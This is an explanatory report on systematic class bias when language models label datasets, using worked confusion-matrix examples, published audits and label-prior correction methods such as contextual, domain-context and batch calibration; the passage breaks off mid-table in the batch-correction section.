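# Systematic class bias in language-model labelling and its effect on the datasets built from the labels

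## How a language model labels a dataset and how its errors are counted

Class bias in language-model labelling is a language model's consistent tendency to assign one category too often or too rarely when it sorts texts. A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a stretch of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because language models take instructions in ordinary language, a researcher can ask one whether a comment is hateful, whether a document is relevant to a search or which side a tweet takes, and repeat the request for a million texts. The answers form a dataset. People count the labels, compare them between groups and train other software on them, so class bias can affect all of this work.

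An annotator is the person or system that assigns the labels. Student assistants, subject experts and paid crowd workers have traditionally done this work, and often still do. In this report, the annotator is usually a language model.

### From codebook to dataset

Suppose a research team has 10,000 comments from an online forum and wants to know which are hateful. The team first writes a codebook, which defines the categories an annotator has to apply. Its entry for "hateful" might include attacks on people for their religion or ethnicity, exclude insults over a politician's voting record, and give a few examples of each. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat the codebook as part of the measuring instrument because errors depend on the written rules as well as on the model that applies them. But Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined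 50 measurement tasks from leading journals, nearly all of them labelling tasks, and found that in 29 the researchers named their concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it.

The codebook goes into a prompt, the text the model receives. Usually a system prompt, the same for every comment, describes the task, the categories and the form of the answer, and a user prompt supplies the comment. Some teams also include a few correctly labelled comments as examples. A script then sends the 10,000 prompts to the model, often with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) at zero, so that a second run gives nearly the same labels.

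By default, a model tends to answer in prose. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) asked one to rate from 0 to 2 how specific a student's study goal was. It returned a review of the conversation in five points, with a score of 1 at the end. Answers like this can't be averaged directly, so the next step is parsing, which turns each answer into one of the permitted labels.

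The simplest way to parse an answer is string matching, where a script searches it for the label names. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) did this for some 363,000 answers from three 2023 models in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, and recorded the failures. Google's PaLM 2 often refused to classify news headlines, and it sometimes answered "negative" on a five-step sentiment scale whose only negative options were "very negative" and "somewhat negative". Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking* and found that larger models keep to the format much more reliably. Many providers now also offer structured output, which forces the answer into a fixed form, such as one whole number from 0 to 2 plus a text field for the reasoning, but does not guarantee that the label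 is correct.

Some answers stay unusable, and the team must decide how to handle them. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded texts when they set off a content filter, and another that repeated the request until the model returned a number. Only four of the 27 papers in their review explain how answers were converted into labels. The team's choice matters most when refusals are concentrated in one class. Suppose 1,000 comments in a corpus of 10,000 are hateful. If the model refused to process 300 of them and no other comments, and the team dropped those 300, the hateful share would fall from 10% to 7.2% even if the model labelled every remaining comment correctly.

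The labels are stored in a table with one row per comment, containing an identifier, the text, the label, and whatever else the team knows, such as the date or the author's party. Fang and colleagues advise recording the model version and the prompt as well, because a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

Careful teams check a model's labels before reporting results based on them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) studied how researchers run human evaluations of machine-written text, using a model to answer codebook questions about each paper. The team automatically rejected answers of the wrong type and re-ran failures up to two more times. They then compared the model's answers with human ones on 125 papers, and reported results only for questions on which the model's accuracy exceeded 0.75.

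### Three uses of the labels

The simplest use of a language model's labels is counting. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a study of AI's spread across the disciplines, used a model to identify the methods mentioned in research abstracts. Five people checked its work on 911 abstracts, with three people checking each one. On this task, 90.5% of the model's positive answers were right, and it found 99.1% of the cases it should have found.

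Researchers also compare groups. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, an annotator labels sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researcher tests whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

The labels can also be used to train another model, called a student classifier. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) examines whether a model's internal states reveal early on that its reasoning will succeed. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced the training data by marking answers as correct or incorrect. Master's students marked the test set by hand and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of answers, depending on the source of the questions. For the second model in the study, GPT-4o mini also labelled the test set.

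### How common the practice is

Baumann and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and early March 2025. They narrowed 1,592 results to 93 papers that either benchmark language models on social science labelling or advise on using them for it. Eighty-five of these papers recommend the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregard model validation, which means checking whether the model's labels can be trusted for the task at hand. In their own experiments, Baumann and colleagues reached wrong statistical conclusions for about a third of hypotheses, even with the strongest models they tried.

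These papers are about the method, though, so the count describes what researchers are advised to do. Desai and colleagues examined actual use by going through 2,143 papers from flagship social science journals, and found 27 that prompt a language model to measure a concept, covering 50 tasks. Eight of the tasks had no validation. This looks better than the advice would suggest, but the checks were often thin. One paper compared the model's labels with human labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts. If a tenth of the posts belonged to the class of interest, a random 50 would contain about five of them, and a mistake on one of those five would change the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

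Researchers well beyond social science use language models to label data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list medicine, psychology and literature reviews among the uses. They add that many studies never measure how well the model agrees with people, and that the rest mostly report accuracy, F1 scores or similar agreement figures. A small example is the easiest way to see what these figures measure.

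### The confusion matrix

A team counts a model's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are the labels the team treats as correct. They normally come from trained people who applied the codebook, but they can still be wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 models label samples from 14 political science studies with identical codebooks, and the recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. In the forum example, the correct labels are assumed to be known, and exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful. The prevalence of a class is its share of the corpus, so the prevalence of hateful comments is 10%.

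A confusion matrix is a table that compares an annotator's labels with the reference labels. Here are the matrices of two invented annotators, A and B, for the same 10,000 comments.

| Annotator A | Labels it hateful | Labels it not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truly not hateful | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,750 | 7,250 | 10,000 |

| Annotator B | Labels it hateful | Labels it not hateful | Total |
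|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Truly not hateful | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of texts truly in a class that the annotator puts in it. A finds 950 of the 1,000 hateful comments, a sensitivity of 0.95, and B finds 400, a sensitivity of 0.40. Specificity is the share of texts truly outside the class that the annotator leaves out of it. A leaves out 7,200 of the 9,000 comments that are not hateful, a specificity of 0.80, and B leaves out 8,820, a specificity of 0.98. The false alarm rate is one minus specificity, or 20% for A and 2% for B.

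Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. A gets 950 + 7,200 = 8,150 comments right and is 81.5% accurate. B gets 400 + 8,820 = 9,220 right and is 92.2% accurate. B's accuracy is more than ten points higher, even though it misses 600 of the 1,000 comments the team was looking for.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of the classes:

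accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 10%, a point of specificity adds nine times as much to accuracy as a point of sensitivity. An annotator that labelled every comment "not hateful" would be 90% accurate, much more accurate than A. It would also pass a threshold of 0.75 like the one in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, as would always answering "no" to any question whose true answer is "no" nine times in ten.

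A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, so reviewers must first screen thousands of abstracts for the few relevant ones. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test of 18 language models on this task. In one review with about 4,500 abstracts, Google's Gemma 7B was 96.17% accurate and found none of the 172 relevant papers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of them but was only 91.80% accurate. Both models are small by current standards, but accuracy can mislead in this way for a model of any size when so few abstracts are relevant. Of the 29 screening papers that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, 17 report accuracy and only seven give a full confusion matrix, from which a reader could calculate the other measures.

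### Measures that combine the classes

Many papers report an F1 score instead, which needs one more ingredient. Precision is the share of the texts an annotator puts in a class that truly belong there. Of A's 2,750 flagged comments 950 are hateful, a precision of 0.35; for B it is 400 of 580, or 0.69. The F1 score of a class combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

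A class's F1 score is high only when its precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Measure | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 92.2% |
| F1 for "hateful" | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| F1 for "not hateful" | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Share reported as hateful (truth: 10%) | 27.5% | 5.8% |

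B still leads on macro-F1, but by a smaller margin. The two annotators have practically the same F1 on hateful comments, although A wrongly flags 1,800 comments and B misses 600 hateful ones. A's labels would nearly triple the apparent amount of hate on the forum, and B's would cut it by almost half. B is better for a simple count because its total is closer to the truth, but A is far better for a moderator who wants to see the hateful comments.

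*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) proposes choosing between annotators by the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity. A scores 0.875 and B 0.69 on this measure, which reverses their ranking. Using a balanced sample can unintentionally reverse the accuracy ranking too. Fang and colleagues recommend a reference sample with a similar number of texts in each category, which is sensible because a random sample may contain very few texts from a rare class. But on 500 hateful and 500 other comments, A would be 87.5% accurate and B 69%, even though neither labels any differently. If the sample is random within each class, its sensitivity and specificity carry over to the full corpus. Accuracy, precision and F1 do not carry over because they depend on the class mix, so a reader needs to know the mix in the sample used to calculate them.

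A single agreement score does not show the direction of a model's errors. Fang and colleagues compared their model's ratings of study goals with an expert's for ten conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.222, which is poor. The paired ratings show that the model disagreed with the expert seven times, and each time its rating was exactly one step too high.

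## What class bias is and how it differs from random error, group bias and disputed labels

The seven wrong ratings of the study goals were all too high, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, all seven would go the same way only about once in 64 tries.

An annotator has class bias when it consistently mislabels a larger share of one class than of another on texts of the same kind. With two classes, a researcher compares the miss rate, which is one minus sensitivity, with the false alarm rate. Annotator A misses 5% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so it leans towards "hateful". Annotator B misses 60% and wrongly flags 2%, so it leans towards "not hateful". With three or more classes, a researcher compares the error rates of all the classes and checks which labels the misclassified texts receive.

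The difference must be consistent because a small sample nearly always shows some difference. Tai and Li therefore resample their labelled data at random many times and flag a class only if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its precision and its recall excludes zero. The gap also shows whether the model over-reports or under-reports the class. Precision and recall share a numerator, the texts correctly placed in the class, so recall divided by precision is the reported size of the class relative to its true size. When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sorted news reports on political violence in Pakistan, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 on government attacks on civilians. It therefore reported 54% as many of these attacks as the reference labels contain.

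### Equal error rates and a wrong count

Suppose Annotator C mislabels exactly 10% of each class. It misses 100 of the 1,000 hateful comments and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 others, so it reports 900 + 900 = 1,800 hateful comments, or 18% when the true share is 10%. C has no class bias under the definition above, but its count is still badly off because the non-hateful class is nine times as large, so the same error rate produces nine times as many errors there. C would also show the signal that Tai and Li use, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.90.

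The reverse can happen too. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) simulates annotators that usually give the correct label and otherwise draw one at random from the corpus's mix of labels. On the forum, an annotator that guessed like this for a fifth of the comments would guess "not hateful" nine times out of ten. It would miss 18% of the hateful comments and wrongly flag 2% of the others, so its errors would lean towards "not hateful". But the 180 missed comments (18% of 1,000) and the 180 wrongly flagged ones (2% of 9,000) would cancel out, and it would still report exactly 10% of comments as hateful.

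Class bias is better defined by error rates than by the count, because the count depends on the corpus as well as on the annotator. Defined by the count, C would have class bias here and the guesser would not. On a forum where half the comments were hateful, the same error rates would lead C to report exactly 50% and the guesser 42%, so the guesser would have the bias instead. Error rates describe the annotator and its codebook, and a researcher may be able to apply them to a corpus with a different mix of classes.

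The condition for a correct count follows in two steps. Write *p* for the true share of the class, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The apparent share is then

apparent share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

This equals *p* when p × m = (1 − p) × f, which means that the annotator misses exactly as many texts as it wrongly flags. Solving for *p* gives

p = f / (f + m)

Every annotator that makes errors has one such break-even point. The annotator overcounts the class when the true share is below that point and undercounts it when the true share is above.

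| Annotator | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Reported share (truth: 10%) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 27.5% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Guesser | 18% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

### An audit of three small models

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured these error rates for Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The six tasks, each with 280 to 860 tweets from the public benchmark TweetEval, were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte ran every task with four prompts. The neutral prompt gave only the task, the second added language about safety and avoiding harm, the third described the model as a deterministic classification function, and the fourth allowed brief reasoning before the label.

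The three models have similar average macro-F1 scores across the tasks under the neutral prompt (0.66, 0.68 and 0.70), but their errors by class are very different.

| Task | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
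| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr labelled nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets as harmless, while Mistral labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. Kotte calls the first pattern leniency bias and the second overcorrection, and treats them largely as traits of the models. That goes further than the table supports. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen also miss a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flag of the harmless ones, so each model's lean reverses between two closely related tasks.

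All three models labelled too few tweets as opposed to abortion. Of the 280 tweets, 67.5% oppose abortion, 16.4% favour it and 16.1% do neither. Under the neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9%, which is about 24 to 40 points too few. Even if all of Zephyr's "opposed" labels were correct, it missed at least about 59% of the opposed tweets. Many of the missed tweets were labelled "none", which Kotte calls neutrality bias.

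Changing the prompt changed the size of the errors but did not remove them. The safety wording lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the truth. The reasoning prompt raised it to 53.9%, the closest estimate from any model and prompt but still 13.6 points too low. The same prompt made Qwen2.5's estimate worse. One possible reason is that a model's own understanding of a category can outweigh the written instruction. Kotte suspects that training models to give socially acceptable answers contributes to the bias, but the three models differ in too many ways to establish this from the audit.

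In the audit's hate-speech test, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the 500 tweets hateful under the neutral prompt, which is exactly the true share. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others, so the errors cancelled in the total. The break-even point, the true share at which these error rates cancel, is 0.239 / (0.239 + 0.316), or 43%, and the test set happened to have that share. More than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed.

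The reasoning prompt then made Zephyr's labels more accurate but its count less accurate. The miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, while the false alarm rate, inferred from the reported share, fell only slightly, to about 22%. The two kinds of error therefore no longer cancelled out, and the reported share rose to 47.0%.

### Class errors in newer models

Kotte warns against applying these error rates to larger models, and newer ones are better annotators. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 social science tasks. The best of them beat GPT-4's 2023 scores on all but two tasks. The models still make many errors. The top macro-F1 was 84 on spotting misinformation, 60 on sorting kinds of implicit hate, and 31 on rating empathy, where random guessing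 scores 33. Macro-F1 doesn't show the direction of the errors, so evidence on class bias has to come from studies that break the errors down by class.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model Qwen3-32B how probable each label was and took the most probable one. Their main aim was to test whether the probabilities improve regressions corrected with human labels. On 3,575 news sentences, the models matched the most common human label 66.8%, 71.1% and 62.7% of the time, respectively. All three did relatively well on factual sentences but differed substantially on sentences that were partly or wholly opinion, so the errors depended on both the class and the model.

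*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) gives a full confusion matrix for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 20,000 checks of compliance with international accounting standards. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not applicable".

| Consensus label | GPT-4.1: no | GPT-4.1: not applicable | GPT-4.1: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Not applicable | 47.2% | 52.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 14.7% | 1.6% | 83.7% |

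Nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors are "no" answers. The consensus label here is a majority vote among the models under test, so the matrix shows more about how GPT-4.1 differs from the other models than about how it differs from the truth. The pattern persisted on cases where the models disagreed and people supplied the labels, with GPT-4.1 answering "no" on 95.5% of them.

The prompt can also change which class a recent model's errors favour. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts models' errors in each direction when they judge whether a text contains a hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported content. On one set of texts, Claude Opus 4.7 made 29 errors in one direction and 9 in the other. With a different prompt, the counts were 13 and 20. Unequal class sizes can make such counts lopsided, as with Annotator C, but the class sizes were the same for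 both prompts, so the change must come from the model's error rates. On another set, one of the prompts produced 17 errors one way and 18 the other, which is close to the cancellation that Kotte found.

Sometimes several models share the same class bias. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, where a writer can express a feeling (Affect), assess a person's conduct (Judgement) or assess a thing (Appreciation). Three open models found 84% to 90% of the Affect cases but only 16% to 22% of the Judgement cases, so comparing their labels would not have exposed the bias.

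F1 scores for single classes show which classes a model labels poorly, but not the direction of its errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) had models sort citations into ten categories, most of them kinds of misrepresentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an F1 of 0.97 on citations with no supporting evidence and 0.17 on claims more specific than their source. Almost every model scored near zero on the rare leftover category "Other". The F1 of 0.17 could come from using the label too often or too rarely, just as Annotators A and B both have an F1 of 0.51 but make opposite errors.

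### Bias about the people or topic

People often use "bias" to mean unfair treatment of the people a text concerns. With this group bias, the error rate differs between kinds of text within the same class. Annotator A wrongly flags 1,800 of the 9,000 harmless comments. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 are about migrants. If A flags 20% of these and 20% of the rest, it has only class bias. If it flags 600 of the 1,000 and 1,200 of the other 8,000, it also has group bias, because its false alarm rate is 60% on comments about migrants and 15% on the rest. The overall false alarm rate is 20% in both cases, and the confusion matrix is the same.

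*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a case of this in TikTok comments about immigration, which it grouped into 22 topics. The language model flagged too many comments about border control as hateful. That topic accounted for about 3% of the disagreements between the model and people, but only roughly 1% of the test set. The evidence is thin because only about 11 test comments fell under the topic. Dropping them changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, but such an error would matter to a researcher comparing topics.

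### When the right label is in dispute

A model can also appear biased because the reference labels are wrong or debatable. Suppose a second team reviewed the 1,800 comments that A wrongly flagged and judged 500 of them hateful. The corpus would then have 1,500 hateful comments, and A's false alarm rate would fall from 20% to about 15%. A would still lean towards "hateful", but less than it appeared to under the first labels.

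Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to split a model's errors into a part due to the task and a part due to the model. They used four education tasks with ordered labels, such as how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students labelled 40 texts per task with the instructions the model received. If the students err at rate *H* and the model at rate *M*, the part assigned to the task is

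task part = H × M / (H + M)

and the rest belongs to the model. Xu and colleagues compute this separately for errors of one step, which they call boundary errors, and for errors of two or more steps, which suggest a misunderstanding of the concept. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Almost the whole improvement came from the model's part, and the task part differed by less than 1%.

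That stability comes partly from the formula itself. With *H* at 20%, a fall in *M* from 30% to 20% lowers the task part only from 12% to 10%, but lowers the model's part from 18% to 10%. The formula also uses overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the students and the model get the same texts wrong.

The bigger gap for class bias is that Xu and colleagues measure how far a label is from the truth but not in which direction. The seven study-goal ratings that were all one step too high would count as seven boundary errors, the milder kind. Xu and colleagues' terms can also mislead, because they call errors from the task "systematic" and errors from the model "random", whereas a class-biased model's errors come from the model and are systematic.

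Reading the disputed texts is a more direct check. For each common error, Tai and Li read five to ten documents and ask whether the written codebook supports the reference label, the model's label or neither. They show why this matters with a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of EU summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the original team's rules were probably never written down, so a model can't follow them either.

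### Would the alternative annotator test catch it?

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to decide whether a model may replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts that they have all labelled. The test leaves out one person at a time and, for each text, compares that person's label and the model's label with those of the remaining people. Whichever agrees with more people gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The model beats the person left out if its share of points is significantly higher than that person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of a model, and is 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts. A model that beats at least half the people passes. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt.

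If the test is applied to the forum with three experts who never make a mistake, the model ties with the left-out expert when it is right, and only the expert gets a point when it is wrong. The gap in points is therefore the model's overall error rate, and the model passes if that rate is reliably below 20%. An annotator that never flags anything is wrong on 10% of the comments and would comfortably pass on a random sample of 100. Annotator B, wrong on 7.8%, would pass too. Annotator A finds 95% of the hateful comments but would fail, because it is wrong on 18.5% of all comments, which is too close to 20%.

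The test is easier to pass when the human annotators make more mistakes. If each of them misses 20% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the gap for the annotator that never flags anything shrinks to about 3 points, and that annotator would usually pass even at the strictest margin. A study of a rare class needs the modification that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced labels. Sampling by class, as Kotte recommends, also helps.

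The newer version by Omar and colleagues replaces one human label per text with the model's and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default it permits a fall of 10% of the human disagreement. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, this version does catch an annotator that never flags anything. For the fallible people above, alpha is about 0.62, so the permitted fall is about 0.04. Swapping in that annotator lowers alpha to 0.28, and swapping in Annotator B lowers it to 0.46. On real data, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed with each model's best prompt, and none passed on the hate speech dataset.

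A model with a milder class bias can still pass, given enough texts. If it misses 30% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others, it loses agreement on the hateful comments but gains it back on the harmless ones, so alpha stays at about 0.62. It would label 7.5% of the forum's comments as hateful, while the people it replaced would label 9.8%.

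## Preference for a label before the text is read

A researcher can measure one source of class bias without any human labels, because it exists before the model receives a comment to classify.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose a prompt contains the codebook and a comment and ends with "Label:". The model might give "hateful" a probability of 0.12, "acceptable" 0.08, and all other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, the remaining 0.80. Dividing the two label probabilities by their sum gives scores of 0.60 and 0.40, so the label is "hateful". If the researcher deletes the comment and keeps the rest of the prompt, the calculation still produces two scores, and they are often far from equal even though there is no comment to label. These scores are the label prior, the model's preference for a label before it has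 read the text.

### Where the preference comes from

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was so inconsistent as a classifier. Their prompts gave the model a few labelled examples and then a text to classify. On sentences from film reviews, reordering the same four examples could change the accuracy of one of the smaller GPT-3 models from 54.3% to 93.4%.

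"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples and labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. It also favoured words that are common in its training data. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

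The preference typically shifted all the scores in one direction. With one prompt, the model could tell the two kinds of review apart, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 was too low and produced many false positives. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy from the same scores.

Later work has weakened the word-frequency explanation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, examined 14 cases in which a model gave almost every text the same label and one of the two label words was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model chose the more common word in only seven. The prior is specific to each model, and word frequency is not enough to predict it.

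The vocabulary of the corpus can also make a model prefer one label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave random English words to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found no preference between "neutral" and "hate". With random words from a set of tweets for hate-speech detection, the scores were 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although the two classes in that set are nearly balanced. On a forum where people argue about immigration, ordinary words on the topic could similarly pull the label towards "hateful" whatever a comment means. This may partly explain why Mistral flagged so many harmless tweets in Kotte's audit, which used the same benchmark.

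A model's preference can also depend on an option's position in a list. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence of this in multiple-choice questions, and a proposed remedy that estimates the preference by reordering the options.

### Dividing the preference out

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data. The researcher scores the labels for the real comment, scores them again with "N/A" in place of the comment, divides the first scores by the second, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

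corrected score of label *y* = r(*y*) / (sum of r over all labels), where r(*y*) = p(*y* | comment) / p(*y* | "N/A")

"Calibrate Before Use" named its method contextual calibration and noted that its goal differs from that of statistical calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. "Label-prior correction" is a clearer name for the whole family of methods, and "contextual correction" for this one.

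Here is the calculation for the comment above, assuming that "N/A" scores 0.75 for "hateful".

| Step | hateful | acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the comment | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score for "N/A" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First row divided by second | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the score of an empty input. A comment that scored 0.60 for "hateful" is relabelled "acceptable" if an empty input scored 0.75, because the words of the comment lowered the score for "hateful". In one prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried, "N/A" scored 61.8% positive, so a review would have to score higher than that to count as positive. The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

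However, an input like "N/A" is not always neutral. Zhou and colleagues describe a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to answer "yes, it follows". On this task, contextual correction cut the accuracy of a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%.

Fei and colleagues therefore replaced "N/A" with random words from the corpus, as many as an average text contains, and averaged the scores of 20 such texts. This domain-context correction also accounts for how the corpus vocabulary biases the model toward certain labels. On three sets of tweets (hate speech, irony and offensive language), GPT-J with eight examples had an average macro-F1 of 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual correction and 64.2 with domain-context correction. However, random words from a forum with many slurs still include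 slurs, so the "empty" text contains some of the evidence that the correction should preserve.

Both methods work less well on models further trained to follow instructions, which people normally use for labelling. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models, half of them instruction-trained, on 279 tasks. Contextual correction improved performance little or not at all, and it substantially increased label bias in the instruction-trained models. Domain-context correction helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on instruction-trained models when there were eight or more.

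Reif and Schwartz also found that a small preference can have a large effect on a model's answers. If a model scores "yes" at 0.55 and "no" at 0.45 on every text, its average scores are nearly balanced, but it answers "yes" every time. They therefore recommend reporting both the average scores and the accuracy on each class.

### Labels of different lengths

The forum example used "acceptable" as the second label, where most codebooks would have "not hateful". A longer label creates another problem, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B, which chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when labelling questions by topic.

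Averaging over a label's tokens, by taking the *n*th root of the product of its *n* token probabilities, reduces the penalty on longer labels, but it overcorrects when the later tokens are easy to predict. If "hateful" has probability 0.45, "not" has 0.30, and "hateful" after "not" has 0.95, the product for "not hateful" is 0.285, so "hateful" scores higher. The square root of 0.285 is 0.53, so averaging ranks "not hateful" first, mainly because the second word was almost certain to follow the first. For the same reason, averaging produced too many "Business & Finance" answers on the question topics.

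Normalised contextual calibration first takes the root of each label's probability, then divides it by the same quantity for empty inputs. If "hateful" scores 0.40 on an empty input and "not hateful" scores √(0.40 × 0.95) = 0.62, the ratios are 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13 and 0.53 / 0.62 = 0.87, so "hateful" is again the predicted label.

Across eight datasets, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5. Contextual correction on the raw products scored only 15.4, because short labels score high on empty inputs and dividing by those scores lowers them too much. The method's gains were large on tasks with many long labels, such as sorting bank customers' queries (37.8 to 59.5). But it lowered the score on news topics from 83.8 to 78.0 and on five-step sentiment from 42.3 to 38.2. Those tasks have only four and five classes, and the examples in the prompt already covered all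 of them. A codebook with two or three labels resembles these two tasks more than the ones with large gains.

### Batch correction and the true class mix

Zhou and colleagues dropped the empty input altogether. Their batch correction takes the model's average score for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled texts and subtracts it:

corrected score of label *y* = log p(*y* | comment) − (average of log p(*y* | text) over the batch)

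Batch correction needs no extra requests and only about ten texts to work well. With one example per class in the prompt, the smaller PaLM 2 model averaged 66.2% accuracy on 13 tasks uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual correction, 65.0% with domain-context correction and 74.4% with batch correction. For the larger model, the figures were 75.2%, 77.8%, 76.9% and 81.1%, in the same order. However, batch correction lowered the larger model's accuracy on both tests of whether two sentences mean the same, from 73.2% to 70.4% and from 82.6% to 79.6%.

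Judging a model's bias from its average score for each label assumes that an unbiased model would have the same average for every label, which is reasonable when the classes are equally common. But the average for "hateful" can be low either because the model leans towards "acceptable" or because most comments in the forum really are acceptable, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

Annotator C from the previous section, which mislabels 10% of each class, shows the damage. It helps to use log-odds here, the logarithm of the "hateful" score divided by the "acceptable" score, which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose C's log-odds average +3.2 for hateful comments and −3.2 for the others, and vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. A cut-off at zero then gives the 10% error rates. With the forum's 10% of hateful comments, the average over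 all comments is

0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × (−3.2) = −2.56

Batch correction subtracts this average, which is the same as moving the cut-off from 0 to −2.56. Any comment now gets the label "hateful" if the model assigns that label a probability above about 7%.

| Annotator C on the forum | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Reported share (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10% | 10% | 18% |
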